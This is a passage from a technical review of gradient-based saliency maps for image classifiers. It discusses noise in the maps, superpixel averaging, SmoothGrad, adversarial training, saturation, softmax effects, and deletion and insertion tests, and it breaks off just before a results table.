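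Filtering helped less on ViT, a vision transformer. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to smoother gradients and the absence of max pooling and striding, though they add that something else may be happening in transformers. An analyst who averages a transformer's gradients over regions may therefore have less of this noise to remove.

### Differences between training runs

Two networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can have very different gradients. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and order of training images, and all had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each test image, the team computed the mean and standard deviation of the 30 logit gradients at each pixel,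 then divided the overall size of the mean by that of the standard deviation.

The average signal-to-noise ratio was 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. The ratio was also 0.59 for VGG19 and only 0.44 for the much deeper ResNet101. The team also picked out single networks whose maps varied strongly. For a photograph of a golf ball, one such network highlighted an area that hardly overlapped with the one in the mean map. Images that the networks classified more confidently didn't have cleaner gradients.

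They also varied the architecture on small pictures of clothing, training 20 networks for each design. More filters per layer raised the ratio, and more layers lowered it. Adding ReLUs or max pooling to a linear network greatly lowered the ratio. The ReLU's sharp corner doesn't seem to be necessary for the noise, however, because the VGG19 networks trained on Imagenette used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and were about as noisy as the others.

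Other attribution methods also varied between runs. On the Imagenette ResNet18s, the ratio was 0.70 for integrated gradients and 1.00 for LIME, which doesn't use the network's internals. Grad-CAM at the top layer did best, at 2.36. LIME's large variation suggests that part of the variation is real, meaning that the networks respond to different features of the same dog or golf ball. Woerl and colleagues say this too, and stress that the variation doesn't make any single map wrong.

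How much this matters depends on the question. A hospital that wants to learn which features of a tissue sample predict a disease's outcome should worry if a new random seed gives a different answer. Someone checking one deployed network wants to know what that network responds to, including responses it acquired by chance in training. Averaging the maps of 30 networks would improve the ratio about 5.5-fold, according to Woerl and colleagues, but the average map wouldn't describe any one of the 30.

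### How fast the noise shrinks

Suppose the gradient at each of $n$ pixels in a segment is a common true value $m$ plus noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. If the noise at any two pixels has correlation $r$, the variance of the signed mean has $n$ terms from single pixels and $n(n-1)$ terms from pairs:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n s^2+n(n-1)\,r s^2\Big]=\frac{s^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

With $s=1$, the standard deviation of the noise left in the signed mean is as follows.

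| Pixels in the segment | $r=0$ | $r=0.01$ | $r=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Averaging over a larger segment keeps reducing independent noise, but it reduces positively correlated noise only to $s\sqrt{r}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise at one pixel and $r$ is the average correlation between pixels. At a correlation of 0.1, averaging ten thousand pixels removes no more noise than averaging ten independent ones. Max pooling leaves a fine grid in which spikes sit next to gaps. This makes the average correlation slightly negative, so the noise cancels faster than independent noise would. Averaging is less effective against differences between training runs. Woerl and colleagues found coarse variation between networks, with whole areas bright in one map and dark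 in another, and averaging inside such an area leaves it bright or dark.

The mean absolute gradient, which drops the signs before averaging, behaves very differently. If the noise has a Gaussian distribution and there is no signal at all, the average of its absolute values settles at

$$s\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,s$$

no matter how large the region is. A larger region only pins this number down more precisely. Adding a true signal of $m=0.1$, with $s=1$, raises the expected score from 0.798 to 0.802. In a region of 10,000 pixels with independent noise, the signed mean would detect that signal easily, at ten times its standard deviation. The mean absolute gradient would not, since the increase of 0.004 is smaller than its own standard deviation of 0.006. What it detects easily is a difference in noise level, because a region with $s=1.2$ scores 0.96. If the analyst regards the static as noise,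 ranking by mean absolute gradient is largely a ranking by noisiness. (If the static is real sensitivity, the number is correct as it stands.)

Averaging the gradients before taking the absolute value reduces the noise, but less in small segments than in large ones. Under pure independent noise, a segment of 25 pixels scores 0.16 on average and a segment of 2,500 pixels scores 0.016, so small segments tend to rank highest by chance. Even among segments of equal size, one will rank first by chance. With thirty segments of 100 pixels and no signal, the largest signed mean would still average about 0.2, twice the standard deviation of each mean.

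All of this assumes the true gradient is the same across the segment. Where it isn't, as with an edge filter, the signed mean cancels the signal along with the noise.

### Superpixels and the ideal gradient map

Gong and colleagues give the most direct argument for averaging over superpixels. They replace each pixel's gradient with the signed mean of its segment and ask how far the resulting map is from that of an ideal network, a hypothetical one with the same architecture, trained on unlimited data with perfect optimisation. If $g$ is the trained network's gradient and $g^*$ the ideal network's, the loss of the pixel map is the distance $\lVert g-g^*\rVert$. The loss of the grouped map is the distance between the two gradients after both are averaged over the same segments.

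Their Proposition 1 states that the grouped loss is never larger than the pixel loss. Proposition 2 gives the exact gap between the squared losses:

$$L_{\text{pixel}}^2-L_{\text{grouped}}^2=\sum_k |A_k|\;\mathrm{Var}_{p\in A_k}\big(g_p-g^*_p\big)$$

Suppose a segment has four pixels with trained gradients of 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, and the ideal gradient is 0.2 at each pixel. The errors are 0.4, 0, 0.2 and −0.2, and their squares sum to 0.24. After averaging, the trained map is 0.3 everywhere and the ideal map is still 0.2, so the squared errors sum to four times 0.01, or 0.04. Averaging reduces the sum by 0.20, which is four times the variance of the errors and matches the formula. It removes the part of the error that varies within the segment and leaves the part that the pixels share.

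The mathematics is sound, but the loss compares a pooled map with a pooled ideal, so a low loss shows that a map is stable, not that it is faithful to what the score depends on. A method that gave every pixel the value 0.5, for every image and every network, would be useless but have a loss of zero, because its maps for the trained and ideal networks would be equal. Pooling can also hide a real difference between the networks. If the ideal network detects stripes and its gradients in the segment are +0.4, −0.4, +0.4 and −0.4, the pooled ideal is zero, and a trained network that ignores the stripes matches it perfectly.

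The propositions hold for any division of the pixels, including a random one, so they don't favour superpixels. The case for superpixels depends on two further assumptions, that the true gradient is similar within a segment and that the errors are nearly independent. Gong and colleagues argue that the errors are independent because superpixel algorithms don't use the labels or the network. But errors at neighbouring pixels can be correlated however the boundaries are drawn, and the coarse variation that Woerl and colleagues observed suggests that some of them are.

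To test stability, Gong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, and downloaded two versions of EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network for ImageNet, from different software packages. They compared the maps from each pair of networks with SSIM, which measures how similar two images are in local brightness, contrast and structure. Averaging over superpixels markedly raised the similarity for almost all the gradient methods they tried. Some of that rise comes from the averaging itself, because the segments come from the image and so both averaged maps have the same outlines and a single value inside each segment, even when the networks assign different importance to the segments.

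Their fidelity results, which test the maps against the network's output, are more informative. They repeated the tests on 200 ImageNet images with square patches and with the same number of random pixel groups. μFidelity, the remaining measure, is the correlation between the importance of random sets of pixels and the drop in the class probability when those pixels are removed. All values are percentages.

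| Map and test | Single pixels | Superpixels | Squares | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient, deletion (lower is better) | 14.0 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Simple gradient, insertion (higher is better) | 54.2 | 62.9 | 58.0 | 42.9 |
| Simple gradient, μFidelity (higher is better) | 27.9 | 27.2 | 26.8 | 24.1 |
| Integrated gradients, deletion | 11.3 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 21.2 |
| Integrated gradients, insertion | 60.5 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 49.3 |
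| Integrated gradients, μFidelity | 30.8 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 4.6 |

For the simple gradient, superpixels clearly improve insertion and barely change deletion and μFidelity. With 200 images and no error bars, the change in deletion from 14.0 to 13.8 means very little. The small drop in μFidelity may not mean much either, because Muzellec and colleagues found that this measure is biased towards fine-grained maps. Random maps with no information about the network scored 0.31 when they were fine-grained and 0.14 when they were smooth. For integrated gradients, superpixels improve insertion but make deletion worse, so averaging seems to discard some information about which individual pixels matter.

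The square and random groups show that reducing variance isn't enough. Random groups lower the loss in Proposition 1 just as superpixels do, yet they do worst on deletion and insertion for both kinds of map, because averaging over pixels scattered across the whole picture discards information about location. Squares beat single pixels on insertion but do far worse on deletion. The gain on insertion may come partly from the shape of the restored regions. A network can probably recognise a dog sooner from a whole ear than from the same number of scattered pixels, even if the scattered pixels are ranked just as well.

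Gong and colleagues present the scores as evidence that explanations can be made more stable with little loss of fidelity, but they don't claim to have improved fidelity. They accept that instability may matter less to someone debugging a particular network.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the image

SmoothGrad averages over images and leaves the pixels separate. It adds random noise to the image $N$ times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

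$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+\eta_i),\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025), for example, uses 50 copies, with noise whose standard deviation is 10% of the pixel range. As $N$ grows, the result approaches the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the average of $f$ over noisy versions of the image. In the earlier example, $f(x)=|x-0.5|$, the plain gradient jumps from −1 to +1 between 0.49 and 0.51. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the smoothed gradient goes from −0.08 to +0.08, which reflects how little the score changes there.

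SmoothGrad averages out jumps in the gradient between nearby images, and it doesn't require neighbouring pixels to have similar gradients. For the contrast detector $f(x)=x_1-x_2$, it returns +1 and −1 however much noise it adds, while the signed mean over the two pixels is zero. It is much slower than pooling. Muzellec and colleagues timed it at 46.6 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.78 seconds for the plain gradient. It also explains a smoothed version of the score, which may behave differently from the original if the noise is strong enough to disturb the network.

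Gong and colleagues describe the two kinds of averaging as complementary. SmoothGrad assumes that adding a little noise to an image does not change its proper explanation, and superpixel averaging assumes that the pixels in a segment play the same role. In their tests, adding superpixels to SmoothGrad raised the insertion score from 60.3 to 63.7 and left the deletion score at 11.1.

Neither kind of averaging can remove the random variation between training runs, because every noisy copy goes through the same weights. Woerl and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients. On Imagenette, the signal-to-noise ratio between training runs stayed at about 0.7 for ResNet18 and VGG19, and for ResNet101 it was 0.47, compared with 0.58 for integrated gradients alone. They used different subsets of images for the two methods, so small differences aren't reliable. On CIFAR-10, the ratio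 was slightly higher with SmoothGrad than with integrated gradients alone for all three networks, but it never reached 1.

### Training networks to have cleaner gradients

Adversarial training changes the gradients themselves. An algorithm alters each training image by up to $\epsilon$ per pixel to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. To first order, the worst alteration shifts a score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of absolute gradients over the image, the same quantity that absolute pooling computes for a segment. Training against these alterations therefore tends to reduce that sum.

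A penalty on a sum of absolute values tends to push small values to exactly zero. Suppose two pixels carry the same information, the second at half strength, so a linear score needs weights with $w_1+0.5\,w_2=1$. Minimising the sum of squared weights gives 0.8 and 0.4, while minimising the sum of absolute weights gives 1 and 0, so the second pixel doesn't affect the score.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the width of the network grow and $\epsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the training solutions approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among such classifiers, minimises the average sum of absolute gradients plus a measure of the network's complexity. The theorem's training objective matches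 adversarial training exactly only for certain loss functions, and the theorem doesn't cover deep networks. In their experiments, adversarial training consistently lowered the sum of absolute gradients.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured the effect of adversarial training on convolutional networks. They used the Gini index, which is 0 when importance is spread evenly over the pixels and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index for the plain gradient from 0.49 to 0.68. On Imagenette, the index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. The maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the image.

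Adversarial training made the maps worse on another measure of stability, relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits (lower is better). It rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on a set of clothing images. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about noisy images, because adversarial training can also make the logits change less, which raises the ratio even if the map is steadier. Blurring the feature maps after the network's first block during adversarial training lowered the ratio on the clothing images to 11.77 and kept most of the sparsity.

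The networks' accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette. Adversarial training therefore produces a substantially different classifier, and its clean map doesn't explain the original one. When 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, the ratings rose from 2.08 out of 5 for ordinary training to 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. The plain gradient's score changed much less on a test of whether the highlighted pixels drove the prediction. On Imagenette, it was 0.13 for both ordinary and adversarial training, and 0.19 with blurring.

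## How an exact gradient can misstate what a score depends on

A noise-free gradient map can still mislead someone who wants to know about larger changes to the input or about patterns in the world. Functions of one or two variables are enough to show this. Each variable can stand for a single pixel or for a region whose pixels brighten and darken together.

### Saturated scores

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

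$$f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$$

If a score equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1, it rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but its gradient at 2 is zero. Using that gradient as the attribution violates what Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity, which requires a feature to receive a non-zero attribution if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and get different scores. Gradient times input also violates it, because 2 × 0 = 0. Integrated gradients satisfy it because they average the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, then multiply by the change in input. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

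Saturation can reverse a ranking of regions. Take the score

$$f(a,b)=\min(a,1)+0.1\,b$$

with $a=2$ and $b=1$. The gradient is 0 for region A and 0.1 for region B, so B ranks first. But blacking out A lowers the score by 1, and blacking out B lowers it by only 0.1. If $a$ is the total brightness of A's pixels, each of those pixels has a gradient of zero, so averaging plain gradients leaves saturation as it was. Summing integrated gradients over each region gives 1 for A and 0.1 for B, which is correct.

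The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog measured saturation in the fireboat photograph by dimming the picture in steps down to black. The "fireboat" probability rose steeply at low brightness and flattened out at 20% of the original brightness. In the dimmest versions, the gradient maps highlighted the boat and the spout. As the brightness increased, the area around the boat gained weight relative to the boat, and at full brightness the map highlighted pixels below the bridge. The blog measured the flattening, but its claim that these pixels are completely irrelevant to the prediction is a person's judgement, which it doesn't check by removing them.

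A zero gradient can also mean the opposite of saturation. The score

$$f(x)=\max\big(0,\ 1-100\,(x-0.5)^2\big)$$

has a gradient of zero at $x=0.5$, because that is the top of a peak. Moving $x$ to 0.4 or 0.6 wipes out the score entirely. For the same reason, the plain gradient gives both pixels zero in the artificial two-pixel functions of Kapishnikov and colleagues, who add that in real networks the gradient near a peak may not be zero but can point in an arbitrary direction. Pooling doesn't help here either.

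Scores other than class probabilities also saturate. Gu and Dong (2020), in *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, studied networks that enlarge and sharpen pictures. Their scalar score was the amount of edge and texture in a 16-by-16 patch of the output. Plain gradients were usually small and didn't show which features were important. Integrated gradients from a black baseline didn't work well either, because dimming a picture lowers its intensities but doesn't represent the absence of its edges, and the gradients along the path were still saturated. Gu and Dong replaced the black baseline with a blurred copy of the image and reduced the blur step by step. The score climbed sharply over one stretch of this path, and the gradients from that stretch dominated the map. Someone who uses integrated gradients to avoid saturation should therefore check where along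 the path the score changes.

### Two regions that can stand in for each other

Suppose a network recognises a fireboat from its hull or from its spout, and either one is enough. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the hull and the spout are visible and 0 when they are blacked out, a simple score with this behaviour is

$$f(a,b)=1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

The derivative with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, which is zero when the spout is visible. By symmetry, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero too. Blacking out either region alone also leaves the score at 1, but blacking out both lowers it to 0.

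With $b$ fixed, the score in this example is linear in $a$, so the gradient gives the exact effect of removing a single region, which changes $a$ from 1 to 0. But it would be wrong to conclude from the two zero gradients that neither region matters. The comparison below covers this score and two others, all at $a=b=1$ with a black baseline.

| Score | Gradient of each region | Integrated gradient of each | Drop after removing one | Drop after removing both |
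|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either region is enough: $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds half: $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are needed: $ab$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients give each region 0.5 in every row. These values account for the whole score, but they don't distinguish a network that needs both regions from one for which either is enough. The plain gradient distinguishes all three networks, but it makes the first appear to depend on nothing.

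Partial redundancy has the same effect, but milder. With $a=b=0.9$, the first score is 0.99. Each region has a gradient of 0.1, and removing one lowers the score by 0.09, but removing both lowers it by 0.99.

If the two interchangeable parts lie in one segment, summing their integrated gradients gives 1, which matches the effect of removing that segment, but the average plain gradient is still zero. If they lie in different segments, averaging changes nothing. An analyst with 30 segments could remove each of the 435 pairs in turn, but this would miss a set of three regions when any one of them is enough to maintain the score.

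Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a related case, the score $\min(x_1,x_2)$ for two pixels with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, as the plain gradient does. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the two orders in which the pixels can be switched from the baseline to their actual values, gives each pixel 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. But setting $x_2$ to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0, so a region can have an integrated gradient of zero even when the score depends on it.

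### When the score is a class probability

For a network with only the classes "cat" and "dog", the earlier formula for the derivative of a class probability reduces to

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}=p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial S_{\text{cat}}}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\partial S_{\text{dog}}}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

A pixel can have a large gradient for the cat probability $p$ even if it affects only the dog logit. If $p=0.6$, and a pixel has a derivative of 0 for the cat logit and 2 for the dog logit, its derivative for the cat probability is 0.6 × 0.4 × (−2) = −0.48.

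Kapishnikov and colleagues show this in a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the plain gradient for "cat" marks both animals. They explain that removing the dog would lower the dog probability and so raise the cat probability. The gradient is right, because the cat probability depends on the dog, but someone who reads the map as evidence for a cat will mistake the dog for part of that evidence.

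Pooling by mean absolute gradient discards the sign, so the dog ranks high on the list for "cat" with nothing to mark it as evidence against a cat. Signed means don't reliably fix this, because a gradient's sign describes the effect of brightening the pixels, not the effect of the dog being there. Brightening a white dog lowers the cat probability if the network recognises the dog by its brightness, while brightening a black dog raises it if the network recognises the dog by its darkness. Signed sums of integrated gradients do better, and in the photograph they were negative over the dog.

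Competition between classes can also clean up a map. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map for a probability is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}}=P_c\sum_{k\ne c}P_k\,(E_c-E_k)$$

where $E_k$ is the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class $k$. The subtraction removes areas that raise the logit of class $c$ but raise another class's logit just as much. Suppose the dog's fur has a value of 1 in the map for the cat logit and 3 in the map for the dog logit. The difference is −2. Grad-CAM sets this to zero, so the dog disappears from the cat map. A method that takes absolute values would turn it into 2 (before the probability factors), and the dog would stand out more than in the map for the cat logit alone.

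### Confident predictions and small gradients

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. It multiplies every pixel's gradient equally, so in a two-class model it can't change the ranking of regions within an image. But it distorts averages across images, because images on which the network is uncertain dominate them.

Suppose the difference between the two logits has a gradient of 1 on the face and 0.2 on the background in one picture, and the reverse in a second picture. Averaged over the two pictures, the gradient is 0.6 for both regions. If the network gives the first picture a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.99, the average gradients of the probability are 0.126 for the face and 0.030 for the background, which makes the face look about four times as important. Averaging over pixels within a region doesn't correct this distortion, because it comes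 from averaging over pictures. Dividing each picture's gradient map by its own total before combining them would make the two regions equal again, but it would also discard real differences in how strongly the network responds.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), by Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas, suggests the logarithm of the probability as a third option beside the logit and the probability. In the two-class case its gradient has a factor of $1-p$, so it still shrinks as the network becomes confident. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, have no such factor:

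$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{1}{P(1-P)}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i}$$

For any number of classes, the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds rank the regions of a single image identically under any of the pooling rules, because their gradients differ only by a positive constant factor. The logit can produce a different ranking because its gradient leaves out the competing classes.

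The formula shows that most of the apparent flatness in the fireboat example came from the softmax function. Multiplying the gradient of the probability by the pixel values and adding up the results gave only 0.000046, for a probability of 0.999961. Dividing this sum by $P(1-P)$, which is 0.000039, gives about 1.2 for the log-odds. But the log-odds themselves are about 10, and they would fall by more than that if the picture were black, since the probability there is close to zero. The gradient therefore still predicts only a small part of the change. The division also leaves the pixels below the bridge with the same high rank.

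### Adding the same function to every logit

Using the logit avoids both the competition between classes and the shrinking factor, but a logit's gradient can change even when the probabilities do not. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. This adds the gradient of $g$ to the gradient of each logit.

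For example, suppose one two-class network has the logits $x_1$ and 0, and another has the logits $x_1+10x_2$ and $10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are pixel values. The two networks give the same probabilities for every image, and neither network's decisions depend on $x_2$. The gradient of the first logit with respect to $(x_1, x_2)$ is $(1, 0)$ in the first network and $(1, 10)$ in the second, so the irrelevant pixel $x_2$ ranks first in the second network.

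Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a shift into VGG19. They added up the activations in the upper left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps for the logits then highlighted the upper left corner whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Neither the probabilities nor their Grad-CAM maps changed. The demonstration used only a few pictures, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a similar shift, but training wouldn't remove one because the loss doesn't depend on it.

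Averaging over a region doesn't remove this problem. The region's signed mean changes by the mean gradient of $g$ there, and an analyst who sees only the resulting mean can't separate that change from the rest. Differentiating the probability, the log-odds or the difference between two logits avoids the problem. A network that predicts a person's age has no softmax layer, so it doesn't have this problem.

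The logit gradient is correct if the logit is the scalar score, because the logit does depend on $x_2$ in the second network. It becomes misleading when the user cares about the classification but differentiates the logit instead.

The logit gradients of ordinary networks often show the object, even though logit gradients can be arbitrary. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logit for a class also acts as a rough model of what images of that class look like, so its gradient would show which changes make the image more typical of the class. They tested this with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by adding a training objective that made this implicit model match the real images more or less closely. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured the network's accuracy. A closer match made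 the gradients better at identifying pixels the network could do without, and a looser match made them worse. Penalizing large gradients also helped.

They also used the gradients of all these networks to choose pixels for the ordinary ResNet. Gradients from the networks with the closer model or the penalty worked better than the ordinary ResNet's own. This suggests a map can do well on such a test by showing what is typical of a class, even if it comes from a different network.

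Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, rapid wave to a loss can alter its gradient while barely changing the loss. The same method works on any scalar score. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ changes the score by at most 0.001 but can change the gradient by up to 10. If every pixel in a segment has such a wave and the pixels differ in brightness, the added gradients vary in sign and tend to cancel in the signed mean. The waves alone could still raise the mean absolute gradient to about 6.4. Integrated gradients from a black baseline hardly change, because each pixel's attribution shifts by at most 0.001.

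The evidence is mixed on whether logits or probabilities work better in practice. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, particularly for methods that integrate gradients along a path, but think Grad-CAM may do better with logits because vanishing gradients affect it more. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse for both kinds of method. Results for plain gradient methods varied considerably between the two scores.

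### A pixel that is useful but unrelated to the label

Suppose a network has to judge how bright a mole is. The mole's own brightness is $s$, and a lamp adds an unknown amount of light $d$ to the whole photograph. One pixel lies on the mole and another on a white card next to it. Leaving out the card's constant brightness, the two values are

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The best score is $x_1-x_2$, which equals $s$ exactly. Its gradient is 1 for the mole and −1 for the card, so the two weights are equal in size. Yet if the lamp is unrelated to the mole, the card's brightness is uncorrelated with $s$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by cancelling a disturbance in another variable.

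The card is useful. If $s$ and $d$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the best linear prediction from the mole's pixel alone is $x_1/2$, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Adding the card reduces the error to zero.

The gradient accurately describes how the network's score responds to its input, but it is wrong as a description of the data. Someone auditing the network needs to know that the card has a high weight, because the scores would shift if a clinic replaced the white card with a grey one. The same number is misleading for a doctor who hopes to learn which parts of a photograph are related to the condition of moles.

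The gradient also doesn't show how the score would respond if someone changed the scene. Turning up the lamp raises both pixels equally and leaves the score unchanged, while editing only the card's pixel changes the score. Sarpong and Commey warn that gradient-based attributions are causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that papers rarely state these assumptions.

No pooling rule can fix this, because a single image doesn't show how the card and the mole are correlated. If they are in separate segments, averaging leaves both with full weight. If they share a segment, the signed mean is zero, so neither appears in the explanation. Integrated gradients from a black baseline don't mark the card as irrelevant either, because they assign it $-d$ rather than zero.

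Exact gradients can also mislead when pixels are correlated. Suppose two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value $s$ in the data. Networks that compute $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_1-x_2$ all predict $s$ perfectly, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). A faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for the first network and $x_2$ first for the second. Calling the pixels tied would give both networks the same ranking but misdescribe each. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalises this into a theorem, verified with proof-checking software, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear and equally good models use them differently.

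Averaging signed gradients over a segment can help here because it removes differences in how networks split the weight among identical pixels, provided that the segment contains all of them. If both pixels lie in the same segment, their signed gradients sum to 1 for all three networks, because the weights of any exact linear predictor must add up to 1. The sums of the absolute gradients still differ, at 1, 1 and 3.

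### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from an attribution about the score near the image. Suppose the user wants to know whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases, within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. The user may decide by any rule that depends only on the attributions. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer across all models whose score rises in that range, and its sensitivity is the lowest across all models whose score falls.

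The theorem states that for any attribution method that is complete and linear,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule can beat random guessing in this worst-case sense.

Completeness means what it did earlier, except that the baseline score may be an average over many images. Linear means that if the score is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole score. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. A further assumption is that the feature can vary around its current value and the baseline puts some weight outside the interval of interest. Another is that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable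 size are rich enough when the behaviour inside is also piecewise linear.

Two functions of one pixel show how the proof works. The baseline is 0, the pixel's value is 1, and the user wants to know about values between 0.9 and 1.1.

- The first function is $f(x)=x$, which rises through the whole interval.
- The second rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.1 at $x=0.9$, then falls with a slope of −1.

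Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so both have an integrated gradient of 1. A user who sees only this number can't tell whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. The plain gradients are +1 and −1, so brightening it would raise the first function's score and lower the second's.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover plain gradients, which are linear in the required sense but not complete, because their sum doesn't generally equal a difference in score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, a rule based on the gradient can perfectly distinguish a feature that noticeably affects the score from one that barely does. This result formalises the defence that the gradient is right about the model. In practice, though, how small the changes must be depends on the network, and the gradient at a single image isn't enough to determine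 it. For example, the gradient is zero when the score is flat at the image, even if the score rises steeply just beyond it.

The theorem shows what users can't infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients do. Sarpong and Commey misstate it when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

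Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, so it also applies when pixels are grouped. The two functions above illustrate this if $x$ is the brightness of a region. A region's summed integrated gradients may not show how the score responds to changes near the actual image, so they are a poor substitute for the plain gradient if the user wants to know that response.

The worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. Integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to random guessing, although the last three sometimes did much better on tabular data with few features. These results are discouraging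 for pixel maps, but the experiments didn't directly test regional averages. A single pixel also has very little influence on these networks, and with smaller changes the output sometimes didn't change at all within the computer's numerical precision.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the network on altered inputs. They show that if the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, $n$ random changes of up to $\delta$ will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

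$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and will never report an effect where there is none. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five evaluations are enough for a probability of 92%. For ten pixels that can all vary independently, they estimate about 20,000 evaluations. Treating a region as a single variable, for instance by brightening all its pixels together, keeps the number small: thirty regions would need 150 evaluations under the same assumptions. But the answer would then apply only to uniform brightening, and other changes to the region would need tests of their own.

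## Tests that remove or restore the highest-scoring regions

If a regional ranking is right, removing the top regions should lower the score faster than removing the same area elsewhere. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines the usual version of this test, deletion, as a curve. If $u_k$ is the set of the $k$ most important pixels and $x_0$ is a fill value such as zero, the curve gives

$$D(k)=f(x\ \text{with}\ x_i=x_0\ \text{for every}\ i\in u_k)$$

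for each $k$, and the deletion score is the area under it. A smaller area means that the score fell sooner. For insertion, the reverse test, a larger area is better.

Regional averages do well or badly on both tests depending on how experimenters count what they remove, what they put in its place, and whether they retrain the network afterwards.

### Removing superpixels until the class changes

In 2019, Hartley and colleagues divided the ImageNet validation images into Quickshift superpixels and scored each superpixel by the sum of its absolute pixel values. They then removed the highest-scoring superpixels one at a time until the network got the class wrong. In a second run, they removed the lowest-scoring superpixels first. A good ranking causes an error early in the first run and late in the second. They also checked how often each method picked the same top superpixel as LIME with 1,000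 samples. The results for ResNet50 were as follows.

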